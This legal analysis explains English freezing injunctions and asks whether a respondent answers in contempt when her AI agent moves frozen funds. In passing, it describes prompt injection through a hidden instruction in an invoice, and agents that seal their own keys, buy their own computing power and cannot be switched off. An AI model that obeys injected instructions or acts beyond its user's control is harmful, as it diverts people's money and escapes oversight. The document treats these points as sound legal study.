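# AI agents and freezing injunctions: who answers when an AI agent moves frozen assets

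## What does a freezing injunction forbid, and how can an AI agent move money?

A freezing injunction is a court order that forbids a person from disposing of, dealing with or reducing the value of assets, so that enough remains to pay a judgment. Lawyers also call it a freezing order or, after an early case, a Mareva injunction. The party who obtains it is the applicant, and the party whose assets it freezes is the respondent. A respondent who disobeys may be found in contempt of court and imprisoned.

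For most of the history of freezing injunctions, respondents who broke one moved the money themselves or had a relative, a banker or a company do it. Some respondents can now use an AI agent, which is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions, which can include payments. If a respondent's AI agent pays away frozen money, the applicant will want to know whether the respondent has broken the order, whether it helps the respondent to say that the software acted on its own, and whether the companies that make or run the software must also answer for the payment. No reported decision appears to deal with those facts, so any answer has to start from the wording of the standard English order and from what courts have held about people and companies.

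### Why courts freeze assets

A claim for money can take years, which gives a defendant who expects to lose time to empty the accounts. A freezing injunction is meant to stop the respondent from dealing with assets in a way that would leave too little to meet the judgment (Dougherty, Clerk and Mackenzie, *A Practical Guide to Freezing Orders*). Section 37 of the Senior Courts Act 1981 lets the High Court grant an injunction wherever that appears "just and convenient". In *Frozen 2*, a talk he gave as judge in charge of the Commercial Court, Henshaw (2025) dates the first freezing injunction to late May 1975, in *Nippon Yusen Kaisha v Karageorgis*. The *Mareva* case followed, and the orders became known as Mareva injunctions.

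A judge can make the order before a claim begins, while it is under way or after judgment. *The Civil Procedure (Amendment) Rules 2025*, which replaced the rules on interim remedies from 6 April 2025, allow an order before the claim only if the matter is urgent or the order is otherwise desirable in the interests of justice. After judgment, the applicant no longer has a case to prove, and the order keeps the assets frozen during enforcement. Dougherty and colleagues note that it may then be wrong to allow the respondent the usual freedom to trade in the ordinary course of business.

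An applicant who has no judgment yet must show a serious issue to be tried, assets against which a judgment could be enforced, a real risk that the respondent will dissipate them, and that the order is just and convenient. The evidence of risk has to be solid, and liquid assets make the risk greater. In *Osbourne v Persons Unknown* (2022), the judge accepted that cryptoassets might pass through many accounts "at great speed", so that the claimant could hardly trace them. Software that makes payments at any hour without human involvement plausibly adds to that concern.

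A freezing injunction binds the respondent personally and does not attach to the assets. It gives the applicant no security over them, no ownership and no priority over other creditors, and the applicant may still find too little to collect at the end. The order does not itself stop a payment. A bank that knows of the order blocks the account to avoid being in contempt. Where no such institution can block a transfer, the assets stay in place only if the people who can move them obey the order.

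A freezing order that later turns out to have been a mistake can badly harm the respondent. Henshaw warns that these orders can damage businesses and careers for years, and says their proper purpose is to preserve assets for enforcement, not to put commercial pressure on a defendant. Judges usually make the first order without the respondent present. The applicant must therefore disclose the points against the application, promise to pay compensation for any loss if the court later orders it, and return for a second hearing, usually 7 or 14 days later, where the respondent can object.

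### Contempt of court

Contempt of court covers both breaching a court order and interfering with justice in other ways. Anyone alleging a breach must prove it beyond reasonable doubt, according to *Contempt of court reform*, an article in Counsel. This is the criminal standard, even though the order usually arises from an ordinary civil claim, which the judge decides on the balance of probabilities. The court can impose a sanction to punish the breach, to secure obedience, or both.

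According to the Law Gazette, contempt can lead to a fine, confiscation of assets or up to two years in prison, and an estimated more than 100 people a year receive an immediate or suspended prison sentence for it. That figure covers every form of contempt, so it doesn't show how often respondents go to prison over frozen assets. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, has recommended ending the distinction between civil and criminal contempt but keeping the criminal standard of proof. In its announcement, *New framework to modernise contempt of court laws*, the Commission said that the second part of its report would follow in 2026 and that the Government would decide what to implement.

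The front page of the order carries a penal notice in capital letters. It warns the respondent by name that disobedience may be contempt of court and lead to prison, a fine or the seizure of assets. It also warns anyone else who knows of the order against doing anything that helps or permits the respondent to break it. Technically, the notice is an endorsement on the order, not part of it.

### The model order, paragraph by paragraph

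The text behind that notice follows the April 2025 version of the Ministry of Justice's *Model Order for a Freezing Injunction* (2025). Under rule 25.14 of the Civil Procedure Rules, an applicant must adopt the model's wording, "modified as appropriate", and must draw any change to the judge's attention at the hearing. The guidance at the head of the model adds that the applicant must explain the reasons for each change. In *Hamza Lakhany v Danyaal Hasan*, on the National Archives' case-law site, a High Court judge remarked that an order outside the model form "does create difficulties". *Babanaft, legal expenses and asset disclosure* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, argued a year after the model's introduction that several clauses still needed revision. No paragraph of the model mentions software or AI, so an applicant who wants a clause about AI agents has to justify it as a departure.

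Paragraph 5 defines how the prohibition applies to acting through others. Under paragraph 5(3), a respondent who is an individual must not do a forbidden thing personally, through others acting on the respondent's behalf or instructions or with the respondent's encouragement, "or in any other way". Under paragraph 5(4), a respondent that is not an individual, such as a company, must not do it itself, by its "directors, officers, partners, employees or agents", or "in any other way". The established legal meaning of "agent" is a person with authority to act for another, the principal, and so to bind them. The software industry's use of the same word for its products does not decide whether an AI agent comes within either paragraph.

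Paragraph 6 sets out the prohibition. In the domestic form, the respondent must not take assets out of England and Wales, or in any way dispose of, deal with or reduce the value of assets there. The worldwide form extends the second restriction to assets anywhere. Both forms specify a sum of money, normally the value of the claim plus an allowance for interest and costs, and the respondent may use assets as long as the value of the rest stays above that sum. That value is the market value after deducting mortgages and other security. Under the worldwide form, a respondent whose assets in England and Wales are worth less than the sum must not use those, and may use foreign assets only if the total stays above it.

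Paragraph 7 covers the respondent's assets in whoever's name they are held, including jointly owned assets. Its extended definition of assets also includes an asset that belongs to someone else if the respondent has direct or indirect power to deal with it as an owner could. An optional sentence adds that the respondent has this power if a third party holds or controls the asset on the respondent's direct or indirect instructions. Paragraph 8 has space to list specific assets, such as a house, a business or a bank account.

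Paragraph 9 sets out the exceptions. A respondent may spend a stated weekly sum on ordinary living expenses and may pay for legal advice and representation. Dougherty and colleagues put the usual weekly sum at £1,000 to £2,000. The order also permits dealings "in the ordinary and proper course of business". A respondent who needs more can agree higher limits in writing with the applicant's lawyers under paragraph 10, or ask the court to vary the order under paragraph 16.

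Paragraph 11 requires the respondent to tell the applicant's lawyers, within a set time and to the best of their ability, what assets they own, where those assets are and what they are worth. Paragraph 12 requires them to swear to that information in an affidavit, and wrongfully refusing to provide the information is itself contempt. Mishcon de Reya point out that the model order does not make clear the date at which to value volatile assets such as cryptocurrency, or whether the respondent must correct the figures when they change. Both problems could arise before the affidavit is due if the respondent's AI agent trades overnight.

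The paragraphs near the end of the order deal with people other than the respondent. Under paragraph 17, any person who has notice of the order and knowingly assists in or permits a breach is in contempt. Such a person is a third party with notice, and when a technology company counts as one is a separate question. Paragraph 19 relieves banks of any duty to ask how a respondent will use a withdrawal that appears to comply with the order. Paragraph 20, which appears only in worldwide orders, contains the Babanaft proviso limiting the order's effect on people outside England and Wales. Those the order still affects include the respondent and any person within the court's jurisdiction who has received written notice there and can prevent acts abroad that would breach the order or assist in a breach.

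### How an AI agent makes a payment

An AI model on its own produces text and cannot move money. A payment happens when the software around the model turns that text into an instruction and attaches a credential that a bank, a card network or a blockchain will accept. The credential may be a bank login, an access key for the bank's systems, a payment token (a code that stands in for a card number) or the private key to a cryptoasset wallet (a secret number with which the software signs transfers).

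A person starts the process by setting a goal, for example to pay suppliers on time and earn a return on spare cash. Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, a survey of 317 works, divides what follows into six steps. The survey concerns blockchains, but an ordinary supplier's invoice passes through much the same sequence:

1. The AI agent observes: it reads the invoice, the account balance and perhaps a market price.
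2. The model reasons about that material and forms a picture of what the person owes and owns.
3. It plans an action, such as paying £4,000 today from one account and not another.
4. An authorisation check compares the plan with spending limits, a list of approved payees or a human's decision.
5. The software executes the plan by attaching the credential and sending the instruction.
6. It verifies that the payment arrived and records the result.

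The user may be involved only at the fourth step. If they have set the software to approve all payments, or those below a certain size, their last decision about a particular transfer may be the goal they typed months earlier. Errors can also enter well before the check at the fourth step. Algithami lists prompt injection, in which an outsider can hide instructions in text the AI agent reads, among the dangers of the first step.

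A company that issues an access key to its systems can usually restrict or cancel the key later. Algithami describes a private key, by contrast, as a bearer asset, meaning that whoever possesses it controls the assets and nobody can recall the permission. A finished transfer on a public blockchain is also irreversible. For these reasons, Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, considers it unacceptable to give an AI agent an unrestricted corporate card or private key, and recommends wallets with built-in limits instead.

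Engineers are building payment systems for this kind of user. Gong describes one called x402, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase documents. A program asks a website for data, the site replies with a price, and the program sends a payment in a stablecoin (a cryptoasset designed to hold a steady value). An intermediary checks and settles the payment, and the site releases the data, all without a human visiting a checkout page. However, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, found that cryptocurrency still lacked significant traction in payments and that its supporters had yet to demonstrate its advantages for AI agents over centralised alternatives. Bank and card payments therefore deserve at least as much attention as wallets when a court considers what an AI agent can do with frozen money.

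### Who can stop the payment

What matters most for a freezing injunction is who could have prevented the transfer, and that depends on where the credential is.

An AI agent may have to ask a company to move the money. A bank, for example, makes the payment when the agent asks, but can refuse. A wallet provider, which stores the keys to cryptoassets or helps to use them, can have the same control. The user gives instructions through an account with the company, and normally stops the agent by withdrawing its access to that account. The company can also stop the agent, whether or not the user asks.

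Alternatively, the user keeps the main authority and delegates a limited, revocable part of it. Newer wallets allow this because they are programs on the blockchain that check each transfer against rules before it goes through. Gong says such a wallet should support controls including spending caps, time limits, lists of permitted payees, human approval above a threshold and emergency revocation. He argues for placing the firm limits as close to the wallet as possible, so that they hold even if the AI agent misbehaves. The user can then cut off the agent without asking any company. A user who instead copies the private key into the software has less control, because anyone with the copy can keep signing transfers until the assets are moved elsewhere.

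The third arrangement, in which nobody can withdraw the key, relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer chip that isolates a program and its secrets from the rest of the machine. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes AI agents that generate their own keys inside such a chip and seal them there. Nobody can then extract the key, look inside the program or sign in its place, not even the person who set it up. The paper's example is Spore.fun, a system launched in 2024 whose AI agents hold wallets, issue tokens to fund themselves and create successors. Much of the paper is deliberate fiction about the year 2035, so it is better evidence that the arrangement exists than that respondents use it. Allen and colleagues attach "important provisos" to the protection that trusted hardware gives. They list unstoppable autonomous agents among the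 dangers of combining AI with cryptocurrency, but leave open which of these dangers are realistic.

Even if the key is sealed, a program that runs on a single server can be shut down by whoever controls that server, although the assets then stay locked behind the key. The AI agents in Hu and Fangting's account avoid this by using their own money to buy computing power from decentralised networks. Such an AI agent stops when its wallet no longer holds enough to pay for computing power, and anyone can restart it by adding funds.

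People use "autonomous" both for an AI agent that chooses its own steps and for one that nobody can switch off, but the two properties are largely independent. An AI agent may decide which supplier to pay, when, and from which account, with no human involved, and still stop as soon as its user cancels a card. A program with no AI in it can be almost impossible to stop. Smart contracts, the programs that run on a blockchain, follow fixed rules, and the people who wrote them cannot recall them after launch. Hu and Fangting recount that opponents of one smart contract, The DAO, needed a contested change to the entire network to halt it in 2016. A respondent who pleads that an AI agent was autonomous may therefore mean that she did not choose the payment or that she could not prevent it, and each plea calls for different evidence.

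### The example of Ms R

Suppose Ms R runs a business in her own name. A claimant sues her for money, and a High Court judge makes a freezing injunction against her in the model form, with £1,000,000 as the sum in paragraph 6. She holds assets in England worth £1,150,000, free of any mortgage or other security. She may use a little less than £150,000 without relying on any exception, because the remaining assets must still exceed £1,000,000.

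On those figures, the domestic form of the order is the natural choice. An applicant for a worldwide order has to show that the respondent's assets in England are not enough to satisfy the claim, and Ms R's appear to be enough.

Ms R has run an AI agent since well before the claim to pay her suppliers and trade for her. She set its goals and gave it the means to pay, and it does not ask her about each transaction. The developer is the company that makes the AI model or the agent software, and the host is the company whose computers or platform it runs on. The payment credential may be held by a company, by Ms R under a delegation that she can revoke, or inside a sealed chip. The AI agent is running when the applicant's lawyers serve the order on her.

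## Is a transfer by an AI agent the respondent's own act?

Suppose two weeks after the applicant's lawyers serve the order, Ms R's AI agent sends £200,000 from her English account to a company abroad, as part of a trade it selected. Ms R does not see the payment beforehand. The payment leaves her with £950,000 in England, and none of the order's exceptions covers it. Whether she has broken the order depends first on whether she made the transfer, because she would not have breached it if a thief had emptied the account.

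An applicant could argue that the AI agent acts for Ms R, as an employee or a relative might, or that it is a tool she used to make the payment. The applicant could also argue that the label does not matter, because paragraph 5(3) of the model order ends by forbidding her to act "in any other way". Existing law best supports the view that the AI agent is a tool. On that view, the closing words of paragraph 5(3) make it hard for Ms R to reply that the order does not cover software.

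### The wording of paragraphs 5(3) and 5(4)

The word "agents" appears only in paragraph 5(4), the version for companies, where it ends a list whose other members are all legal persons. The Ministry of Justice model uses the singular "agent" once, in paragraph 20, for an agent "appointed by power of attorney", a document that authorises one person to act for another. In both places the word most naturally means a legal agent.

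Paragraph 5(3), which applies to Ms R, refers to "others" instead. They need no authority to bind her, and her encouragement is enough. The paragraph would therefore cover a brother who moves her money after she hints that he should, even if he has no authority to sign contracts for her.

Older English injunctions commonly restrained a defendant "by himself, his servants or agents", and lawyers often added "or otherwise howsoever". Without that addition, if the defendant used software, the applicant would have had to show that the software was an agent or that the defendant had acted "by himself". The standard English form used before April 2025 put "in any other way" directly after the words about the respondent's own act and dealt with other people in a separate sentence. Singapore's standard form does the same. The 2025 model combines the two sentences and moves "in any other way" to the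 end, after a comma. This looks like tidying, and the drafters probably did not mean to narrow the order.

The Federal Court of Australia's example order has one list for every kind of respondent. The list includes directors, employees, agents and others acting on the respondent's behalf, and ends with "any other way". An Australian applicant can therefore argue about the word "agents" even against an individual, while an English applicant can do so only against a company. The difference probably matters little in practice, because all three countries' forms include "any other way".

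### Why an AI agent is probably not a legal agent

The clearest statement of the rule is in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's summary of the law that US courts apply to principals and their agents. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, written shortly before the Restatement appeared in 2006, quotes its definition of agency, under which one person agrees that another shall act on their behalf and subject to their control, and the other consents to do so. DeMott adds that the basic doctrines are similar throughout the common-law world. The Restatement is therefore a reasonable guide for an English court, though it does not bind one.

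Both parties to an agency relationship must be persons. Section 1.04 of the Restatement defines a person as an individual, or an organisation, government or other entity that can hold rights and incur obligations. According to a comment on the section, a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent, and programs are at present instrumentalities of the people who use them. The test is legal capacity, and intelligence matters little. As DeMott explains, a child with minimal physical and mental ability can act as a legal agent, and can even bind an adult to a contract that the child could not have made alone. A far more capable program cannot be an agent, because it cannot hold rights or incur obligations.

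The requirement of consent supports the same conclusion. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, observe that a human agent agrees to come under the principal's control and software does not. They also show how much of agency law depends on the agent having something to lose. In their example, a person authorised to spend up to $100 on sending a document spends $150 and has to bear the extra $50. An AI agent could not owe that money. Computer scientists use "agent" more loosely, for any program that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. Desai (2026) opens an article by setting a standard AI textbook alongside the Restatement's account of agency as a consensual relationship between persons.

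Some scholars have proposed giving sufficiently sophisticated programs the status of legal agents, so that a well-developed body of law would protect the people who use and deal with them. Kolt (2026) uses agency law more narrowly, applying its concepts to problems with AI agents such as hidden information, discretion and loyalty. He argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work on software that makes uninterpretable decisions at great speed. Agency law can help analyse these problems even if no AI agent is ever a legal agent.

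Treating the AI agent as a legal agent could also hurt the applicant, because it could open a defence that Ms R does not otherwise have. A principal answers for what a legal agent does within the scope of some authority, so Ms R could reply that the overseas trade went beyond anything she had authorised. DeMott says that a malfunctioning program is not in the position of an employee who goes off on a "frolic" of his own, for whose wrongs the employer is not liable.

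The better reading of "others" in paragraph 5(3) is that it means other people and companies. The reference to encouragement does not fit software easily, because it suggests someone who can decide whether to respond. Under paragraph 17, any "person" who knowingly assists a breach may be in contempt, and a court would probably expect those through whom a respondent acts to be able to receive that warning. The word might still extend beyond legal agents to software, because the model order does not say "other persons" and an ordinary reader could well describe software as acting on Ms R's behalf and on her instruction.

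A company may still fall within the word on the facts of a particular payment. When Ms R's AI agent uses her bank login, the bank, which is a legal person, moves the money on what it takes to be her instruction. The applicant can then argue that Ms R disposed of the money through the bank. Whether that argument succeeds depends on whether the instruction was hers, which is the same question about the software, asked about the instruction instead of the transfer.

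It is harder to treat the host in this way, because providing a service, or expecting to gain from one, does not by itself create agency. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a case about automated cryptocurrency trading, the Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) refused to treat an exchange as the agent of the traders who used it, and compared its platform to a messaging application between two users. DeMott makes a related point with *Batzel v Smith*, an American case in which a company gave $8,000 to sponsor a website. The court held that the sponsor was not the principal of the person who ran the site, because it had no right to control what he published.

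### The AI agent as Ms R's instrument

If the AI agent is not a legal person, the natural conclusion is that Ms R made the payment by means of it. DeMott classes an "electronic agent" with typewriters, calculators and fax machines, as an object that a person uses in dealing with others. On her account, a malfunction therefore has the same consequences for the user as the malfunction of any other machine, even if neither the designer nor the user anticipated it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, American legislation on electronic contracts, takes the same view. It defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that a person uses to initiate or respond to something without an individual's review, and the official commentary calls it a tool of that person.

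English judges have reached similar results without using the word. In *Quoine*, the Singapore Court of Appeal reviewed two of their decisions. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), Lord Denning said that the owner of an automatic ticket machine makes an offer by holding the machine out as ready to take money, and the customer accepts by putting money in. In *Software Solutions Partners* (2007), insurers had set criteria in a program that brokers used to obtain cover. The High Court held that an insurer had undertaken to abide by the policies the program generated, even if it was unaware of a particular policy. The car park and the insurer were each bound by contracts that nobody there had individually decided to make.

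In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about fares, and the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The Canadian tribunal rejected that argument (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, *Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026). The case concerned what a company had told a customer, and the tribunal had no power to imprison anyone, but it shows how an adjudicator may react when a business presents its own software as a separate wrongdoer.

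Ms R has a serious reply, which is that her AI agent selected the trade, the counterparty and the amount, and might have selected something else an hour later. A typewriter, by contrast, prints the letter that the typist strikes, and the insurers' program applied criteria that the insurers had chosen. The American commentary describes a machine that acts "within the limits of its programming", but it dates from before programs could turn a general goal into a plan. On this view, the tool analysis suits older software but becomes artificial when the software makes the decision.

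Criminal law, however, has long dealt with a similar problem where the intermediary is human. English courts treat a person who uses someone else to commit a crime as having committed it personally if the other person is too young or too ignorant to be guilty. In *R v Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted her baby dead gave poison to his nurse and said it was medicine. The nurse put the bottle aside, and the nurse's five-year-old child later gave some to the baby, who died. The judges upheld the mother's conviction for murder, although she had not planned for the child to give the poison. A result can still be attributed to the person who set events in motion even if the intermediary could choose what to do and events took an unexpected course. The analogy is incomplete, because the mother intended the death, while Ms R may have intended only a profitable use of spare cash.

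Whether a transfer is Ms R's own act probably depends mainly on how it relates to the task she set. When the AI agent pays a supplier's invoice, the payment is hers in every ordinary sense. The £200,000 trade is also the kind of thing she deployed the agent to do, although she did not choose that particular trade. If an outsider diverts money to himself by hiding instructions in an invoice, the transfer is much closer to a theft from her account. Contempt raises the separate questions of what Ms R had to know or intend, whether it helps her that she had forbidden such a payment, and whether it matters that she set everything up before the order existed.

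The argument that a transfer is Ms R's own act is stronger if the AI agent signs with her bank login or with a permission she can revoke, because it is then using her power over her assets. An AI agent that generated its own key inside a sealed chip, buys its own computing power and takes no further instructions is much less like her tool, so the applicant would have to rely on Ms R's earlier acts in creating and funding it.

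### "In any other way"

On their ordinary meaning, the closing words of paragraph 5(3) extend the order to any means by which Ms R disposes of assets. Without them, she might object that the order lists only personal action and action through others, and that an AI agent is neither. Paragraph 6 is similarly wide about the kind of dealing, because it forbids her to dispose of assets "in any way". An applicant who relies on both paragraphs need not define "AI agent" precisely.

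There is a reasonable argument for a narrower reading. A respondent who breaks the order can go to prison, so she is entitled to know from its words what she must not do. If the words have two meanings, the court should prefer the one that does not punish her. Lawyers also commonly use the specific words in a list to interpret the general words at the end. Paragraph 5(3) mentions only the respondent and other people, so "in any other way" might cover only further ways of using people. Applicants draft these orders, and one who is worried about software can ask the judge for a clause that expressly covers it.

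This reading makes the phrase almost redundant, because people who act on Ms R's behalf, on her instruction or with her encouragement already include nearly everyone through whom she might act. The argument would also put much simpler technology outside the order. A respondent could schedule a bank transfer for midnight and say that the bank's computer had made it. Strict reading protects respondents from doubtful meanings, but it does not require judges to narrow words that are plainly wide. In *JSC BTA Bank v Ablyazov* (2015), the UK Supreme Court accepted that judges should read freezing orders restrictively because of the penalties, but still gave full effect to the extended definition of assets.

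Strict reading helps Ms R more on the question of whether the transfer was her act. The subject of the sentence in paragraph 5(3) is the respondent, and "in any other way" widens only the means by which she might do what it forbids. The applicant must still prove that she did it, which requires showing a connection between her and the payment. If a hacker took over the AI agent and made a transfer, the phrase would not make that transfer hers. Where the connection is doubtful, Ms R should have the benefit of the doubt.

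### What the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce said about AI and liability

The most authoritative recent account of English law on AI is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement on liability for AI harms, published on 7 July 2026, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The Taskforce is an industry-led body that explains how existing law applies to new technology. Its statement is not law, but English judges have adopted its earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* (2026), so a judge hearing Ms R's case may well look at this one.

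The Taskforce defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous". SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) lists three features as legally significant: an unpredictable relationship between inputs and outputs, opaque reasoning, and limited user control over the result. Ms R's AI agent has all three to some degree. The Taskforce nevertheless concludes that AI has no legal personality in English law and so cannot owe duties or be liable.

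Vicarious liability makes one person, typically an employer, answer for a wrong that another has committed. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains the Taskforce's reasoning that nobody can be vicariously liable for what an AI tool does, because the other must be a legal person who is liable, and AI is not a legal person. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses the tool negligently.

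None of this was written with freezing injunctions in mind. The Taskforce limited the statement to harm that nobody caused deliberately and to private law, where a successful claim usually leads to compensation. Bristows' *Can AI be sued* describes the draft as excluding criminal law. A judge dealing with contempt, however, decides whether someone disobeyed the court and what punishment should follow, and the respondent may have deliberately used the AI agent to empty her accounts.

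The conclusion about personality should still apply, because it does not depend on the type of claim. An AI agent that cannot owe a duty of care cannot owe obedience to an injunction either. An applicant could not usefully name it as a respondent, and it could not be a "person notified" of the order under paragraph 17. The conclusion about vicarious liability rules out only the argument that the AI agent committed a contempt for which Ms R must answer. The applicant could still argue that Ms R committed a contempt herself, and the tool analysis supports that argument.

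Two other parts of the statement offer closer analogies. The first is the Taskforce's discussion of non-delegable duties, which a person cannot discharge simply by giving the work to someone else. *What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) gives the Taskforce's example of an NHS Trust that buys a diagnostic tool from a developer. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the Trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer, although it may seek a contribution from the developer. Similarly, the respondent to an injunction cannot pass her duty to obey it to a contractor. But non-delegable duties are rare, and they protect someone from harm. English courts have not classed obedience to an injunction among them, so the comparison supports the applicant's case but does not prove it.

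The Taskforce's treatment of defamation, which considers who published a statement that an AI model wrote, is closer to the facts. Mishcon de Reya report that the Taskforce asks whether a person "participated in, or authorised" the publication. A person is more likely to have done so if they reviewed the output first, or if they deliberately deployed the AI to publish statements to the public in the course of business. Ms R did not review the £200,000 payment, but she deliberately deployed an AI agent to make payments in the course of her business. If deploying an AI for a purpose can make someone the publisher of a statement they never read, it can plausibly make Ms R the payer even though she never saw the transaction.

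### Whose knowledge counts: *Quoine v B2C2*

What Ms R knew about a payment is a separate question from whether the payment was her act. The leading common-law decision on the knowledge of people who trade through software is *Quoine v B2C2*. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, and B2C2 traded on it using a program that a Mr Boonen had written. He had set the program to offer the cryptocurrency ether at 10 bitcoin each, far above the market price, if the exchange's list of orders became empty or abnormally thin. That happened on 19 April 2017 because Quoine had failed to make necessary changes to some of its systems. The exchange's software closed out other customers' positions and bought ether for them at B2C2's price. Quoine then reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

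Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that a majority of four judges upheld the ruling that Quoine was liable for reversing the trades. Quoine had argued that the trades were void because the buyers had made a mistake about the price and B2C2 had known of it. No human at B2C2 knew of the mistake when the trades were made, so the court had to decide whose knowledge to examine and at what point in time.

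The trial judge, quoted in SCL's *What is the difference between a cryptocurrency trading platform and a kitchen*, looked at the programmer's state of mind when he wrote the relevant part of the program. The Singapore Court of Appeal agreed that the programmer's knowledge mattered but also counted what he learned up to the moment of the contract, because otherwise someone who learned of a mistake after writing the program could let it run and profit. The court held that it was enough if the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken person would ever accept the offer, and meant to take advantage of that. He need not have foreseen the particular mistake. The majority found that the programmer, Mr Boonen, neither had this knowledge nor meant to take advantage.

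The most useful point in *Quoine* for freezing injunctions is that a party's state of mind still matters when software makes the transaction. Two academic critics of the trial judgment had warned that a trader who uses software would otherwise escape the law of mistake entirely, since the trader knows nothing at the moment of contract. The court avoided that result by looking at what the people behind the transaction knew. A judge could take the same approach to a respondent who set an AI agent to work and deliberately avoided watching it.

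The specific rule about programmers is much less useful because the court limited it to deterministic programs. Clifford Chance's *Singapore Court of Appeal Allows Claims Against Cryptocurrency Exchange* (2020) defines these as programs that always produce the same output from the same input and cannot develop their own responses to changing conditions. A judge can trace a trade made by such a program back to the instruction that produced it, but can't do this with an AI agent that plans its own steps, because there may be no line of code that corresponds to the £200,000 payment.

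Mr Boonen had also written the program for the company that traded with it. The people who built Ms R's AI agent work for a developer that probably doesn't know of her, and their state of mind is irrelevant to whether she disobeyed a judge. The Singapore Court of Appeal referred at one point to the programmer "or the person running the algorithm", and the second description fits Ms R. But the court was deciding, on the balance of probabilities, who should bear a commercial loss, and had no reason to consider whether knowledge inferred from a program's design would be enough to send someone to prison.

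### The UNCITRAL rules on automated contracts

The Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025) sets attribution rules that apply whether or not a program is deterministic. UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, adopted it in July 2024, and the UN General Assembly recommended it to states that December. It has no legal force until a state enacts it. It applies when someone forms or performs a contract using a computer system that can act without a person having to review or intervene.

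Under Article 7, the parties to a contract may agree on a procedure for attributing a system's actions. If they have not, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system "for that purpose". Nobody may deny attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected. If these rules applied to the £200,000 trade, it would be attributed to Ms R rather than the host, which runs the software but does not use it to trade on its own account. If an outsider took over the AI agent to enrich himself, he would arguably be the person using it for that purpose, and the resulting payments would then be attributed to him rather than Ms R.

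Under Article 8, which is optional for states, the other party to a contract may not rely on an automated action if the party to whom it is attributed could not reasonably have expected it, and the other party knew or should have known that. If Ms R's AI agent agreed to pay £200,000 for something obviously worth £200, the seller might be unable to enforce the bargain, but the action would still be Ms R's. UNCITRAL thus separates who acted from whether that person should bear the usual consequences. A court dealing with contempt could sensibly do the same, by deciding first whether the transfer was Ms R's act and then whether her state of mind makes it punishable.

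Article 10 seems even more directly relevant. It provides that, unless the law provides otherwise, a party who fails to comply with a rule of law does not escape the consequences "on the sole ground that it used an automated system". An applicant could rely on this, but a freezing injunction is an order to one person, and it is debatable whether disobeying it is a failure to comply with a "rule of law" as the drafters meant the term.

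Contract law also differs in that it attributes automated actions to protect people who rely on them. A supplier who receives an order from a customer's software needs to know that the customer will stand by it. The applicant for a freezing injunction has not relied on anything the AI agent did. Article 7 leaves the legal consequences of attribution to other rules, so it supports calling the transfer Ms R's act but does not help show that the act was a contempt.

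### Proposals to change the AI agent's legal status

Under the tool analysis, the AI agent has no obligations of its own, and some lawyers doubt that this can last. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability* mentions that a Law Commission discussion paper raised the possibility of legal personality for some AI systems. Blycha and colleagues do not share the Taskforce's confidence in existing law. They describe a "legal attribution gap": technical systems can confirm that an AI agent had permission to use an account, but cannot establish who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted the authority on which it acted. They propose a register that ties every AI system to one or more identified legal persons. However, they are promoting their own architecture, and the gap is widest where several organisations' AI agents work together.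 Ms R's case is simpler because one person set the goal and supplied the money.

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by O'Keefe and colleagues, is the most direct challenge to treating AI agents purely as tools. It proposes that the law impose duties directly on AI agents without making them legal persons. An agent would have to obey the law, but would not thereby gain rights or own property. Developers would design it to be loyal to its user only within legal limits, so that it refused illegal instructions. The proposal concentrates on high-stakes uses such as government, and on core parts of constitutional and criminal law, so a private person's trading software falls outside its main focus.

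The idea would appeal to the applicant in Ms R's case, because an AI agent that knew of the injunction and had a duty to obey it would decline the £200,000 transfer, whereas punishing Ms R afterwards may not bring the money back. The model order would need new wording, since paragraph 17 applies only to persons. A respondent might also argue that, because the AI agent had its own duty, the breach was the software's and not hers. That argument should fail, because two parties can both have a duty to obey the same order, as a company and its directors already can. And if an AI agent has no property or liberty for a court to take away, the applicant would still need a person whom the court could fine or imprison.

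## Which transfers by the AI agent are forbidden?

Even if a transfer counts as Ms R's own act, she breaks the order only if paragraph 6 forbids that kind of dealing, the order covers the asset and no exception applies. She may therefore comply with the order when an AI agent pays her suppliers £200,000, but break it when the agent only moves her savings from one investment to another.

### Remove, dispose of, deal with, diminish the value of

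Removing an asset means taking it out of England and Wales, for example by wiring sterling to a bank in Dubai. Disposing of an asset means parting with it, whether by payment, sale or gift. "Deal with" is wider. Dougherty and colleagues say it includes selling an asset or charging it, which means offering it as security for a debt. If Ms R's AI agent pledges her cryptoassets to a lender, she has dealt with them even though she still owns them. She can also diminish the value of an asset without transferring it, for instance by draining the bank account of a company whose shares she owns.

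Removing a cryptoasset from England is hard to define, because the record of who holds it exists on computers all over the world. Dechert's *Home Advantage* (2026) reports that English courts are increasingly willing to treat cryptoassets as located where their owner lives, most recently in *Smithers v Persons Unknown*. If Ms R lives in England and the same test applies to her order, her AI agent removes nothing from England when it moves coins between her own wallets, wherever the computers are. However, judges have used the test to decide whether an English court can hear a claim, which is a different question from whether someone is in contempt. RPC's *Cryptocurrency* (2026) also notes some uncertainty in the earlier cases about where these assets are. Their location matters mainly under the domestic form of the order, since the worldwide form restricts dealings with assets anywhere.

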